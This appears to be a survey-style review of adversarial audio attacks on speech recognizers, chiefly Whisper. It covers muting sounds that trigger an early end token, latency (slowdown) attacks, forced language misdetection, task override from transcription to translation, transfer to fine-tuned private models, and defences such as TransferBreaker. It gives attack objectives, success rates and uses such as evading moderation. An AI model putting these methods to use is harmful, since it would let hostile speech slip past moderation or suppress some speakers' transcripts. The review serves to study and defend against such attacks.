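| Small | 98.7% | 93.5% | 53.4% | 59.1% | 39.2% | 65.7% |
| Medium | 97.8% | 95.2% | 10.5% | 50.7% | 21.7% | 15.5% |

Raina and colleagues observe that the attack tends to succeed less often as the language gets further from English. The pattern is loose, since the small model was muted most often on Korean and the medium model least often on French. The test also changed the spoken language, the language token and the task token together. Transcribing French speech into French would have helped to separate their effects. The results show only that a sound trained on English transcription may fail under other conditions, especially on the larger models.

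Sounds computed for one size of Whisper had a 0% success rate on another in all six pairings that the team tried. The researchers attribute this to the end token having no real pronunciation. Every model has to learn that "zoo" goes with a particular sound, but different models can learn to associate the end token with different sounds. To test this, they compared the vectors that each model uses for its tokens. In every size of Whisper, the vector for "zoo" lies near those for "Z" and "ch", while the neighbours of the end token differ from one size to the next.

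They turned this comparison into a rule for predicting whether any one sound could mute two given models, but the rule seems unreliable. Under the rule, no single sound could mute both the English-only tiny and base models. Yet when they trained a sound on those two models and small together, it muted tiny on 98.4% of recordings and base on 99.1%, though it never muted small. An attacker can therefore make one sound work on some models by training for it, but this is difficult.

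The team did not test Whisper's large models. The nearest evidence is the fixed-sentence attack by Liu and colleagues, which also relies on an early end token. It succeeded on 96.0% of recordings with large-v3-turbo and on 83.9% with large-v3, the lowest rate among six Whisper models. Their sound is longer and has to control several tokens, so these figures aren't a direct estimate of how often muting would succeed. But they show that an attacker can trigger an early end token in the large models too.

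### Evading moderation and protecting private speech

Raina and colleagues name two uses for muting. Someone could put the sound in front of hateful audio to get it past a platform that screens transcripts, since the transcript would be empty. Someone could also put it in front of a private recording so that an eavesdropper who intercepts the file can't transcribe it automatically.

Both uses work only if the other side runs the model the sound was computed for, or one that shares its weakness. The team acknowledges that a platform or an eavesdropper could defend against the attack by using several different recognizers, though this costs more. Either could also recover the transcript by cutting off the first second of the file. An eavesdropper who cares about one recording has good reason to try this when clearly audible speech gives an empty transcript, but a platform that processes millions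 of uploads may never check. The attack therefore seems better suited to evading moderation than to protecting privacy.

### Quieter sounds and a simple filter

*Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Wong and Shen, 2025) repeated the muting attack on the English-only tiny and small models, using TED talks. With the original limits on length and loudness, the sound muted tiny on all test recordings and small on 95%. A quarter of the amplitude (12 dB quieter) worked at least as well, with rates of 100% and 98%, but at an eighth the rates fell to 74% and 9%. When shortened to 0.4 seconds, the quarter-amplitude sound still muted tiny on 80% of recordings and small on 95%.

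Most of these figures come from a single run, and some are erratic. For example, the 0.4-second sound muted Small on 95% of recordings, but a 0.5-second one muted it on only 74%.

Wong and Shen then relaxed the goal from complete to partial suppression. Instead of requiring the end token to come first, they rewarded it anywhere among the first few tokens:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \sum_{j=1}^{J} \frac{1}{T_j}\sum_{t=1}^{T_j} \log P\big(y_t = \text{end} \mid \delta \oplus x^{(j)},\, y_{<t}\big)$$

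$T_j$ is a small fixed number of tokens, or the length of the transcript if that is shorter, and $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. A transcript that stops after two or three words is nearly as useless as an empty one, so the attacker might be able to use a less noticeable sound.

They conclude that the relaxed goal allows a shorter and quieter sound. Their results for Whisper tiny support the claim about length. A 0.3-second sound emptied 88% of transcripts under the relaxed goal and 38% under the strict goal.

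The evidence that the sound can be quieter is weak. At an eighth of the original amplitude, 43% of transcripts were empty with the relaxed goal, compared with 74% with the strict one. At a sixteenth, Wong and Shen report a WER of 97%, which is hard to reconcile with their other results because only 9% of those transcripts were empty and the average length fell by just a tenth, about what one would expect if Whisper had transcribed the other 91% normally. On the small model, the search for the relaxed goal did not converge, and it muted far fewer recordings than the strict goal did.

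Wong and Shen also tested some simple defences on tiny, against the strict version of the attack at a quarter of the original amplitude. Mu-law compression, a telephone technique that stores samples more coarsely, had no effect. A low-pass filter that weakened all frequencies above 7 kHz reduced the share of empty transcripts from 100% to 35%, without harming the transcription of recordings that didn't contain the sound.

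Stronger filtering gave less protection. At cutoffs between 5 and 6 kHz, 55% to 69% of transcripts were still empty. If the filter worked by removing frequencies the attack depended on, a lower cutoff should have helped at least as much. The filter may instead disturb a finely tuned pattern, in which case the best cutoff could differ for every sound.

Even with the low-pass filter set at 7 kHz, a third of the recordings stayed muted, and the attacker in this test did not know about the filter. The filter is differentiable, so an adaptive attacker could include it when optimising the sound. Wong and Shen did not test this, and they describe the filter only as a potential basis for a defence.

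### Keeping the decoder running

Liu and colleagues came across both kinds of failure with an attack whose training objective does not include the end token. They trained a prepended sound to push the encoder's output as far as possible from its normal values. On six Whisper models the WER was between 99.7% and 103.4%, which is about what either empty transcripts or completely wrong ones of normal length would score. On two encoder-decoders from the Omnilingual family it was 151% and 181%, so those models must have written many more words than the speaker said.

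Haque, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *SlothSpeech*, set out to cause such overlong output deliberately. An attention decoder runs once for every token, so a longer transcript takes more time and energy. They added noise to each recording, computed to delay the end token. In substance, their objective is

$$\min_\delta\; \|\delta\| + c\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i^{\,\text{end}} \;-\; \ell_n^{\,\text{second}}\right)$$

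where $n$ is the current length of the transcript, $\ell_i^{\,\text{end}}$ is the score of the end token at step $i$, and $\ell_n^{\,\text{second}}$ is the score of the second most likely token at the last step. (The published formula adds the last term, but the description calls for raising that score.) At the last step the end token has the highest score. Once the runner-up overtakes it, the decoder writes another token, and the search continues with the longer transcript.

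The team attacked Whisper and two other encoder-decoders, Speech2Text and Speech2Text2. On LibriSpeech, with the noise measured by its total energy, the averages were:

| Recognizer | Tokens, clean | Tokens, attacked | Time, clean | Time, attacked | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech2Text | 22 | 1,001 | 0.22 s | 8.7 s | 40 times |
| Speech2Text2 | 24 | 153 | 0.57 s | 10.7 s | 19 times |
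| Whisper | 23 | 43 | 0.38 s | 0.64 s | 1.7 times |

Every attacked Speech2Text transcript ran to the experimenters' chosen maximum of 1,001 tokens, so the figure of 40 depends on that limit. Speech2Text also reached the limit on at least one unaltered recording from another collection.

Whisper's average running time rose by 60% to 69% across three collections. Someone giving a voice command to a car, one of the team's examples, would wait an extra quarter of a second. The slowest recordings took six seconds and produced up to 441 tokens, close to the 448 that Whisper's decoder can hold. Whisper therefore could not have matched the thousand tokens that Speech2Text produced, but the limit doesn't explain why Whisper averaged only 43.

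Haque and colleagues say only that Whisper is more robust. Delaying the end of a transcript is harder than bringing it forward, because the attacker has to keep the end token from ranking first at every step, rather than make it rank first once. A decoder that falls into a repeating loop may keep going without further help, and Speech2Text seems to fall into loops easily. A better search for adversarial noise might also have slowed Whisper more. The team compared the size of its noise with that of random noise, which left Whisper's running time almost unchanged. It gave no SNR and ran no listening test, so it is unclear how audible the attack was.

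A CTC model is immune to this kind of slowdown. It makes one prediction per encoder vector, so the amount of computation depends only on the length of the recording.

Translation and image-captioning systems share this weakness. *SlothSpeech* adapts earlier attacks on them, according to the survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025). Another survey, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), reports that changing a single character or token in the input increased the running time of three translation systems by 85% to 3,153%.

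*Never Stop Speaking* (Cheng, Xiang and colleagues, August 2026) extended the attack to speech language models, which answer spoken questions aloud. Between 83% and 87% of the altered recordings made the three models generate audio until they reached the token limit. The output was more than four times as long as normal, and much of it was silence. The attack needs white-box access. It carried over to other models only 7% to 13% of the time and weakened under MP3 compression.

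## Changing Whisper's language or task through the audio

Whisper's special tokens also set the language of the transcript and whether the model transcribes or translates, and an attacker can interfere with both settings. Olivier and Raj used noise at 45 dB to make Whisper detect the wrong language, which pushed the WER above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian. In *Controlling Whisper*, Raina and Gales (2024) made the medium model translate French speech into English even though they had set it to transcribe.

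### Settings that the audio can change

A recognizer that only transcribes English can get words wrong, but it can't write Serbian or produce a fluent English translation of a French sentence. Whisper can do both because it learned to. With $y_0$ for the start token, $\ell$ for the language token and $t$ for the task token, its output has the probability

$$P(\ell, y \mid X, t) = P(\ell \mid y_0, X)\,\prod_{i} P(y_i \mid y_{<i},\, t,\, \ell,\, y_0,\, X)$$

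If the operator has not specified a language, Whisper detects it by taking the most probable language token, and all the text that follows depends on this choice. An attacker therefore has to change only one prediction, as with muting.

The operator sets the task token, so the attacker cannot change it. But the decoder conditions the tokens that follow on the audio as well, and nothing in the architecture guarantees that its output will match the specified task when the audio makes a different kind of text more probable.

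Whisper had little training on what to do with a wrong language token. Radford and colleagues labelled each training recording with a separate language detector. They kept a recording for transcription only if the detected language matched the transcript. If the two differed, they discarded the recording unless the transcript was in English, in which case it became a translation example. A wrong token therefore appeared in training only when the detector had made a mistake. (One such batch was large: most of the 9,000 hours of supposed Welsh translation data turned out to be English speech with English captions.)

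Whisper sometimes misidentifies the language even without an attack. On FLEURS, a collection of the same sentences read aloud in 102 languages, the best Whisper model correctly identified the language of 80.3% of recordings in the 82 languages its training data covered.

### Fooling the language detector

Olivier and Raj used PGD to make a chosen wrong language $\ell'$ as probable as possible:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\; -\log P(\ell' \mid y_0,\, x+\delta)$$

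The attack was tested on Whisper medium with 100 Common Voice recordings in each of seven languages, and it tried to make the model detect English, Tagalog or Serbian instead. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 45 dB, the noise had 1/178 of the speech's amplitude. The search for this noise took 30 steps, far fewer than either of the study's attacks on the transcribed words.

The next table sets their results beside the error rates that Radford and colleagues measured for the same model on FLEURS, without an attack:

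| Spoken language | WER without attack (FLEURS) | Effect of the attack (Common Voice) |
|---|---|---|
| Armenian | 60.1% | WER above 100% |
| Lithuanian | 41.1% | WER above 100% |
| Czech | 21.3% | WER up to 75% or more |
| Danish | 19.5% | WER up to 75% or more |
| Indonesian | 10.2% | WER up to 75% or more |
| Italian | 5.2% | Rise of 16 to 60 points |
| English | 4.4% | Rise of 16 to 60 points, unless the target was English |

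For Armenian and Lithuanian speech, the output was mostly a nonsensical mix of the true and target languages. Serbian was the most damaging target for most of the languages, but not for Danish or Indonesian.

Olivier and Raj plotted WER under attack against the hours of training data in each language and found that the languages with the least data had the highest WER. But part of this trend exists without an attack. Radford and colleagues found that Whisper's WER on FLEURS halves with every 16-fold increase in a language's training data, so it is already much higher in Armenian than in Italian. If the FLEURS rates are a fair guide to Common Voice, the attack added at least 40 points to the WER in Armenian and 65 or more in Indonesian. The attack leaves Armenian speakers with a useless transcript, but it may not add more errors for them than for speakers of languages with more training data.

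It is also unclear why the attack affected Italian less. Olivier and Raj report the WER but not how often the detector chose the target language. The noise may have left the detected language unchanged on many Italian recordings, or the decoder may have transcribed Italian better despite a wrong language token because it was trained on so much Italian.

The two researchers also computed a universal 30-second sound that they added to each recording to make Whisper detect Serbian. They trained it on 70 recordings, ten per language, at 40 dB. The sound raised the WER by 20 to 40 points in every language. It did less damage than noise fitted to each recording, although its amplitude was 1.8 times as high. The test recordings were new but in the same seven languages as the training recordings, so the result doesn't show that the sound would work on other languages, such as Turkish.

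Whisper's choice of language can make it omit whole passages, even without computed noise. Yanuka, Giryes and Alper (2026), in *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models*, joined FLEURS recordings in two different languages and gave them to Whisper large-v3. The WER was 54%, compared with 15% when both halves were in the same language. Whisper chose one of the two languages in 286 of the joined clips, and in 218 of these it wrote nothing for the half in the other language. Someone could try to keep speech out of Whisper's transcript this way with an ordinary audio editor, though they would have little control over which half Whisper dropped.

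### Overriding the task

Raina and Gales assumed that the attacker can change the audio but not the operator's settings. They looked for one sound $\delta$ to put in front of any recording:

$$\hat\delta = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \prod_{j=1}^{J} P\big(y^{(j)}_{\text{translate}} \mid \delta \oplus x^{(j)},\; t = \text{transcribe}\big)$$

Here $y^{(j)}_{\text{translate}}$ is Whisper's text output for the $j$-th recording in translate mode, so the attacker needs no human translations. Computing the sound requires the model's weights.

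This is harder than muting because the sound has to produce a different text for each recording. The same group's muting sound worked on nearly every English recording, while the weakest task-override sound, which was the same length, switched fewer than half of the French ones.

Raina and Gales tested three attack strengths on French speech from FLEURS. They scored the output against English reference translations using WER and two standard translation measures, BLEU and COMET. BLEU measures how many word sequences the output shares with the reference, and COMET uses a trained model to compare meaning. Higher scores are better for both. "P(English)" is a text language detector's average confidence that the output is in English.

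| Setting and attack | Length | Amplitude limit | P(English) | WER | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe, no attack | – | – | 0% | 115% | 0.4 | 14.9 |
| Transcribe, weak attack | 0.64 s | 0.02 | 42.9% | 91.5% | 8.6 | 16.5 |
| Transcribe, middle attack | 0.64 s | 0.2 | 62.4% | 79.4% | 11.0 | 32.9 |
| Transcribe, strong attack | 5.12 s | 2.0 | 98.2% | 57.6% | 17.5 | 47.4 |
| Translate, no attack | – | – | 100% | 55.3% | 17.4 | 51.0 |

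### Switched or untouched

The 42.9% for the weak attack means that about 43% of the recordings came out as English translations and the others as French transcripts. For nearly every recording, P(English) was close to either 0% or 100%. A stronger attack switched more recordings to English but did not produce more mixed outputs.

The WER figures fit this description. If the weak attack had switched 42.9% of recordings perfectly and had no effect on the rest, the average WER would be 0.429 × 55.3 + 0.571 × 115, or about 89%. Raina and Gales measured 91.5%. The same calculation gives 78% for the middle attack and 56% for the strong one, both within two points of the measured rates.

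COMET fits less well, because by the same calculation the weak attack should have scored about 30, but it scored 16.5, barely more than ordinary French transcripts. Some of its English output may therefore have been poorly translated, which would contradict the claim that a successful attack makes Whisper behave as if it were in translate mode.

The two peaks probably arise because the decoder bases each token on the text it has already produced. Once a transcript opens in English or French, a switch to the other language is very unlikely, so the sound may decide the language within the first token or two. The sound could still shift the probabilities gradually, with the transcript switching only when English becomes more likely than French. Raina and Gales don't report those probabilities, which would show whether the shift is gradual. The measure also makes two peaks more likely, because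 a text detector is usually almost certain about the language of a full sentence.

### Compared with the real translate mode

The strong attack on French matched the real translate mode on BLEU and came close on COMET. Raina and Gales then computed a new sound for each of three other languages, with the same length and limit:

| Spoken language | P(English), attacked | BLEU, translate mode | BLEU, attacked | COMET, translate mode | COMET, attacked |
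|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 98.2% | 17.4 | 17.5 | 51.0 | 47.4 |
| German | 95.5% | 18.9 | 13.0 | 45.0 | 23.8 |
| Russian | 95.4% | 14.6 | 10.4 | 40.6 | 16.8 |
| Korean | 98.1% | 9.7 | 8.5 | 34.9 | 18.4 |

The attack switched the output to English almost every time for all four input languages, but the German and Russian translations lost about 30% of their BLEU score and half or more of their COMET score. The share of outputs in English therefore overstates how well the attack reproduces translate mode.

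One cause is inserted text. The translations of 167 of the Russian recordings began with "however, it is clear that", which appeared in only one translation without the attack. Raina and Gales suggest that the sound sometimes comes to resemble a spoken phrase, which Whisper then outputs. Lu and colleagues had noticed something similar in the sounds they made for an earlier attention model.

Raina and Gales also compared the attacked output with Whisper's normal translations. The two differed by 21.3% of words for French, 51.3% for German and 55.9% for Russian. Insertions account for three quarters of the increase from French to Russian, but only about 40% of the increase from French to German. The attacked German translations also had many more dropped and replaced words than the French ones.

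Raina and Gales's translate-mode scores understate Whisper medium's usual quality. On FLEURS, Radford and colleagues reported BLEU scores of 28.6 for French, 31.4 for German and 24.8 for Russian, and Raina and Gales's scores are about 60% of these in all three languages. Such a consistent ratio suggests a difference in decoding or in how the two teams prepared the text for scoring. The comparison between attacked and normal translations still holds, since both went through the same procedure.

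### A change of task or a change of language?

Whisper translates only into English, so its results can't show whether the sound changes the task or only the output language. Experiments by the same Cambridge group on Qwen2-Audio, which joins Whisper's large-v3 encoder to a general language model, help separate the two. In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) instructed this model to translate English speech into French. When they played a 3.2-second sound before the speech, the model wrote accurate English transcripts instead, with a WER of 6.3%, close to the 5.2% it scored when they asked for a transcript. The sound worked equally well when the instruction asked for Chinese, which they had not used when training the sound.

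The team then asked the model to identify the speaker's gender and reply in French. With the same sound, it still gave the right gender 91.5% of the time, but it replied in English. A second sound, trained on human transcripts instead of the model's own, often made the model transcribe the speech rather than answer, and its accuracy on gender fell to 55.6%. A sound can therefore change the language or the task, and which one it changes can depend on the training text.

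Ma and colleagues also used the spoken language as a trigger. One sound muted Qwen2-Audio on 92.6% of Chinese recordings and on none of the English ones. An attacker could use such a sound to suppress one group's speech while the system appeared to work for everyone else.

### Is the sound imperceptible?

Raina and Gales limit the length and amplitude of their sound to try to make it "somewhat imperceptible". They do not state the scale of the waveform, but software usually represents audio as numbers between −1 and 1. The main alternative, 16-bit integers, would make no sense here, because the weak attack's limit of 0.02 would round to zero in a saved file.

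On the usual scale, samples in a standard audio file range from −1 to 1, so the strong attack's limit of 2.0 does not restrict any sound that such a file can hold. If the computed sound went beyond that range, saving it to a standard file would cut off the peaks, and the success rate might fall. Raina and Gales do not report how loud the sound was.

Even the middle attack can be loud. If a recording peaks at an amplitude of 0.35, the attack's limit of 0.2 allows a burst of noise that reaches more than half the speech's peak. The weak attack's limit is about 1/18 of that peak, and a listener might mistake its noise for brief static.

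The 98.2% success rate was therefore achieved with five seconds of noise whose loudness is unknown and possibly extreme, and the only attack that might go unnoticed switched 43% of recordings. The strong attack was eight times as long as the middle one and had ten times the amplitude limit, so the experiment can't separate the effects of length and amplitude. The obvious test would be a five-second sound with an amplitude limit of 0.02. Olivier and Raj's noise at 40 to 45 dB is more likely to be hard to hear, but neither paper reports a listening test.

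### Fixing the language or removing the task

An operator who knows the spoken language can set the language token, which makes Whisper skip language detection and prevents attacks that rely on it. Nobody seems to have repeated Olivier and Raj's attack with the language fixed, but Yanuka and colleagues ran a related test inside the model. They identified the directions in the encoder's vectors that distinguish languages, and shifted each recording's vectors toward a wrong language. When Whisper had to detect the language, it picked the wrong one in 28% of recordings and transcribed them in that language. When the team supplied the correct token, the transcripts stayed in the right language and the character error rate rose by only two percentage points.

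This is encouraging, but nobody had optimized the shift to defeat a fixed token. Raina and Gales optimized their attack against one, and the strong version overrode the transcription token on nearly every recording. By their description, the decoder also received the correct language token. Fixing the language should therefore stop attacks that act only on the language detector, but an adaptive attacker could train a sound with the token already in place.

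A model trained for one task offers better protection against a change of task, because audio cannot make it do a task it never learned. Similarly, Raina and Gales left out the smaller Whisper models because they translate too poorly for the attack to achieve much (Radford and colleagues report a BLEU score of 4.7 for Whisper tiny on French). The English-only Whisper models cannot translate and have no language to detect. No published test of the override attack on such a model seems to exist, and one would be hard to design.

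Removing the extra tasks doesn't make the rest of the model safer, though. Olivier and Raj found that the English-only models were easier than the multilingual ones to trick into outputting a sentence of the attacker's choice. Separate models would also be a poor option for languages with little training data, such as Armenian. Radford and colleagues found that sufficiently large models benefit from learning many languages and tasks together.

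A simpler measure would be to check the language of the output. Since the override attack leaves almost no mixed transcripts, a text language detector should catch nearly every French recording that came out in English. This works only if the operator knows which language to expect. Operators of platforms that accept uploads in any language do not, and they are also the most likely to leave Whisper's language detection on.

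## From a public model to a private one

Most of the attacks described so far need the target model's weights. Many companies keep their weights private, so an attacker has to rely on transfer from another model. Whether this works depends largely on how closely the two models are related. Noise computed on public models raised the average WER to 93% in recognizers fine-tuned from those models, while noise computed on two CTC models barely affected Whisper small.

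### Identical training was not enough

The first results on transfer were reassuring for defenders. Hadi Abdullah and his co-workers tested targeted attacks on DeepSpeech2, a recurrent CTC model. They found that almost none transferred, even between models trained with the same settings and random seed, according to the summary in *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022).

In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2022), Abdullah's team linked this failure to six properties of the recognizers, including their recurrent layers, their hand-designed input features and the sizes of the vocabulary and the output sequence. Sequence length matters because every character of the target has to transfer. If each character of a 40-character target transferred to another model 90% of the time, independently of the others, the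 whole sentence would transfer only $0.9^{40}$, or about 1.5%, of the time. An untargeted attack should transfer more easily, because any wrong characters will do.

### Recognizers pretrained on unlabelled speech

Olivier, Abdullah and Raj studied wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and similar recognizers, which learn from unlabelled speech before developers fine-tune them with CTC. In this first step, called self-supervised pretraining, the network typically learns to predict hidden stretches of sound from the rest of the recording.

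The team took 85 LibriSpeech recordings of three to seven seconds and gave each a target sentence of similar length. They optimized the noise for 10,000 steps to minimize the sum of the losses of a large wav2vec 2.0 and a large HuBERT. The average SNR was 30 dB, meaning the noise had about 1/32 of the speech's amplitude.

A search this long can produce noise that exploits quirks of the two source models and fails on others. The team therefore left on dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, so the noise could not depend on any one part. They also checked the noise on a third model, Data2Vec, and kept the version with the lowest loss on that model. Then they tested the finished files on 12 other recognizers.

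The success score was one minus the word error rate (WER) against the target sentence, with a minimum of zero. A score of 50% therefore means that the transcripts matched roughly half of the target's words, and it does not measure how often they matched the whole sentence.

| Recognizer | Self-supervised pretraining | Targeted success | WER against the real words, capped at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
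| Six models | LibriSpeech or Libri-Light | 50% to 81% | 100% |
| WavLM base | Libri-Light and two other collections | 21.7% | 100% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | Common Voice | 19.7% | 100% |
| M-CTC | None | 7.5% | 76.4% |
| Speech2Text | None | 7.3% | 63.3% |
| SpeechBrain transformer | None | 6.5% | 90.6% |
| SpeechBrain recurrent | None | 5.9% | 86.4% |

The two source models had been pretrained on Libri-Light, a very large set of audiobook recordings, so the six most vulnerable models had learned from similar speech. Similar data can't be the whole explanation, though, because WavLM's pretraining also included Libri-Light and the attack was much less successful at making it output the target. WavLM also learned to remove noise during pretraining, which may have protected it.

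Olivier and colleagues describe the four models without pretraining as partly resistant to untargeted attack. That resistance has little practical value, since the noise still caused error rates of 63% to 91%. (M-CTC's was already 21.7% on clean recordings.) The four models did resist attempts to make them transcribe words the attacker had chosen.

### Is pretraining the cause?

The 12 models differ in many ways besides pretraining, so the team also compared versions of wav2vec 2.0 with the same architecture. Some had been pretrained on 60,000 or 960 hours of speech, and others had learned only from transcribed speech. Success rates in this test are calculated by character. Two unrelated sentences match on 15% to 20% of characters, so an attack that scores 20% or lower has failed.

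Noise computed on pretrained models fine-tuned on 960 hours scored 25% to 47% on other pretrained models, but only 7% to 11% on models without pretraining. Noise computed on models without pretraining scored 2% to 4% on pretrained models and only 19% to 23% on other models without pretraining.

The models without pretraining were also less accurate, with WERs of 9.1% and 11.3% on clean speech, which could have affected the comparison. The team checked this with a pretrained model fine-tuned on ten hours of speech, which had a WER of 11.1%. Noise from the large pretrained models still scored 43% on it, so low accuracy does not explain why the models without pretraining resisted the noise.

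Pretraining alone did not make a model a good source of attacks. Noise computed on the ten-hour model scored 13.5% and 5.7% on the two large pretrained models. The large HuBERT was the best source. Its noise scored 56% to 84% on six other models, while noise from the smaller Data2Vec model scored 14% to 25%. An attacker without access to the target therefore has good reason to try several public models.

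Olivier and colleagues attribute the effect of pretraining to shared features, the patterns in sound that a network's internal layers respond to. They argue that a targeted attack transfers only if the two models share many features, and that self-supervised training encourages this. This is plausible because a network trained only to transcribe can ignore anything in the sound that doesn't help it choose the words, whereas one trained to predict hidden parts of a recording must represent more of it. Two networks trained this second way would have less freedom to differ. The ablation shows that pretraining makes transfer easier in this architecture, but it varies the training and doesn't measure feature overlap.

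Three of the models in the ablation started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in how much transcribed speech they were fine-tuned on. Attacks made on one of these models and tested on another scored 43% to 81%. Many companies create this situation when they fine-tune a public recognizer on their own recordings.

### Private models with a public parent

Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, tested how well a private model withstands attacks computed on the public model it was fine-tuned from. They fine-tuned four public recognizers on about 30 hours each of Polish, Portuguese and Arabic speech from Common Voice. The attacker had the original model's weights but could neither see nor query the fine-tuned version. The attack was untargeted and kept the noise at least 27 dB below the speech, which is at most about 1/22 of the speech's amplitude.

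The table gives the average WER over the three languages. The last three columns show WER under attack after ordinary fine-tuning and after two forms of adversarial fine-tuning, which adds attacked recordings to the training data.

| Public parent | Clean, ordinary | Attacked, ordinary | Attacked, standard adversarial | Attacked, TransferBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | 15.6% | 93.4% | 48.4% | 27.5% |
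| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 15.7% | 83.4% | 43.4% | 26.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 18.3% | 100.4% | 41.4% | 31.4% |
| MMS, 1 billion parameters | 15.9% | 93.1% | 38.0% | 26.4% |
| Average | 16.4% | 92.6% | 42.8% | 27.8% |

The same noise gave an average word error rate of 136% on the original public models. Fine-tuning reduced the damage, but an error rate of 93% still makes a recognizer useless.

The team fine-tuned Whisper medium and wav2vec 2.0 on up to 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech. As the data grew from 30 to 1,000 hours, accuracy on clean speech kept improving, but the WER under attack fell by only four or five points and stayed near 82%.

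The muting attack, by contrast, did not carry over from one size of Whisper to another. OpenAI trained each size separately, whereas a fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights and may keep most of the parent's weaknesses. Muting also requires the model to produce one specific token, while Nafez and colleagues needed only to cause errors.

### How TransferBreaker works

TransferBreaker, the defence that Nafez and colleagues propose, takes advantage of the fact that the defender also has the public model. It fine-tunes the private model with this objective:

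$$\mathcal{L}(f_t(x),y) + \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}(f_t(x+\delta),y) + \frac{\lambda_2}{d}\,\big\|h_t(x+\delta)-h_b(x)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $f_t$ is the private model, $x$ is a recording, $y$ is its transcript and $\delta$ is the adversarial noise. The first two terms reward correct transcripts of clean and attacked speech, respectively. In the third term, $h_t$ and $h_b$ are the internal representations of the private and public models, and $d$ is the number of values in them. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are 4 and 2.5.

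The first component of the defence concerns where $\delta$ comes from. Standard adversarial fine-tuning computes it on the model being trained, so the noise keeps changing. Nafez and colleagues compute it on the fixed public model, where they expect the attacker to compute it too. If we treat the loss as linear for small noise of size $\epsilon$, the two methods add different penalties to the ordinary training loss:

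$$\text{standard: } \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_t\|_q \qquad\qquad \text{public model: } \epsilon\,\langle \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_t,\, u_b\rangle$$

$\mathcal{L}_t$ is the private model's loss, and $u_b$ is the direction of noise that most increases the public model's loss. The norm $q$ depends on how the noise limit is defined. The standard penalty shrinks the private model's sensitivity to noise in every direction. The other penalty shrinks it only in the direction an attacker with the public model would use, which is much easier.

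This component accounts for most of the improvement. On its own, it lowered the Polish Whisper medium model's WER under attack to 22.4%, compared with 44.0% for standard adversarial fine-tuning, and the clean WER was also lower. However, the test favours it because the attack noise comes from the same public model as the training noise.

The second component is the last term of the objective, which the team calls latent Jacobian regularization. It pulls the private model's representation of an attacked recording toward the public model's representation of the clean one. The team added it after noticing that recordings with more errors under attack tended to have representations that moved further. Removing the term raised the WER under attack by 1.7 to 4.7 points, depending on the model and language.

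The third component, HybridGrad, prepares the model for attackers who use a model other than the public parent. For about half of the training examples, the search for noise combines gradients from the public and private models. It starts almost entirely with the public model's gradient and gives the private model's more weight at each step, until the two count equally. The resulting noise works on both models, so it should resemble noise that transfers between related models.

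TransferBreaker improves accuracy on clean speech less than ordinary fine-tuning does. The public models had an average WER of 24.5% on the three languages, which ordinary fine-tuning reduced to 16.4% and TransferBreaker to 18.9%. A company using TransferBreaker would therefore lose almost a third of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning.

### An attacker who copies the defence

An attacker who knows about TransferBreaker need not use the undefended public model. Nafez and colleagues tested an attacker who applies the whole defence to the public model with different training data, and then computes noise on this surrogate. The attacker still has no access to the private model. These are the averages for Polish and Portuguese on Whisper medium, wav2vec 2.0 and MMS:

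| Training | Clean WER | Noise from the public model | Noise from a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-model noise only | 15.2% | 23.0% | 56.7% |
| Public-model noise plus standard adversarial training | 16.5% | 28.9% | 45.2% |
| TransferBreaker | 15.8% | 24.0% | 43.1% |

The surrogate undoes much of the protection. The private model was especially vulnerable when trained only on noise from the public model, because it had learned to resist just one source of noise. HybridGrad reduced the damage, but the WER was still 43%, nearly three times the clean rate. The headline figure of 27.8% therefore applies to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence or doesn't train a surrogate.

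HybridGrad's advantage over adding standard adversarial training is also small against the surrogate, at about two points. Its larger benefit is that it loses less protection against noise from the public model. The study covers only untargeted attacks, so it does not show how often an attacker could make a fine-tuned model output a chosen sentence.

### Noise from CTC models against Whisper small

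*Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on live speech that transferred poorly to Whisper. The attacker has to produce noise before hearing the words it will cover, so the system transcribes the first few seconds, uses a language model to predict what comes next, and passes the sound and the text to a small network that generates three seconds of noise at 20 dB. Xie and colleagues trained this network against a large wav2vec 2.0 model.

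The best setting raised wav2vec 2.0's WER from 2% to 35.6%, but it assumed the noise could start immediately. The system actually needed about 0.66 seconds, mostly for the language model. With a one-second delay and the same amount of input speech, the WER was 18.9%.

Accurate prediction probably doesn't explain the attack's strength. Removing the text cut the best result to 15.2%, so the text helped. But the WER was only 23.5% when the team replaced the guess with wav2vec 2.0's own transcript of the coming words. The attack also beat PGD, which reached 17.0% despite having the whole recording. PGD could fit its noise to the exact words, so its lower score probably reflects a weak search of 40 steps.

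Xie and colleagues then tested whether noise made for one model transfers to another. Across 12 combinations of listening time and delay, HuBERT's WER averaged 11.3% with noise made for wav2vec 2.0, and wav2vec 2.0's averaged 8.4% with noise made for HuBERT, compared with about 2% on clean speech. These averages are low because the errors are largely confined to the three seconds that the noise covers.

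All four attacks had little effect on Whisper small. The average WER under each was between 4.4% and 4.6%, compared with about 4% on clean audio. The attacks were a generator trained on wav2vec 2.0, a generator trained on HuBERT, the version supplied with wav2vec 2.0's transcript, and a universal perturbation. The universal perturbation failed on Whisper even though it transferred to HuBERT, where the average WER was 8.5%.

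### Did Whisper's decoder repair the damage?

Xie and colleagues attribute Whisper's resistance to its architecture. They first suggest that the language model inside its decoder could use the surrounding words to override damaged sound. They also point to Whisper's different input features and word pieces, its encoder's access to clean sound before and after the noise, and its training on varied, transcribed speech. They did not test any of these explanations separately.

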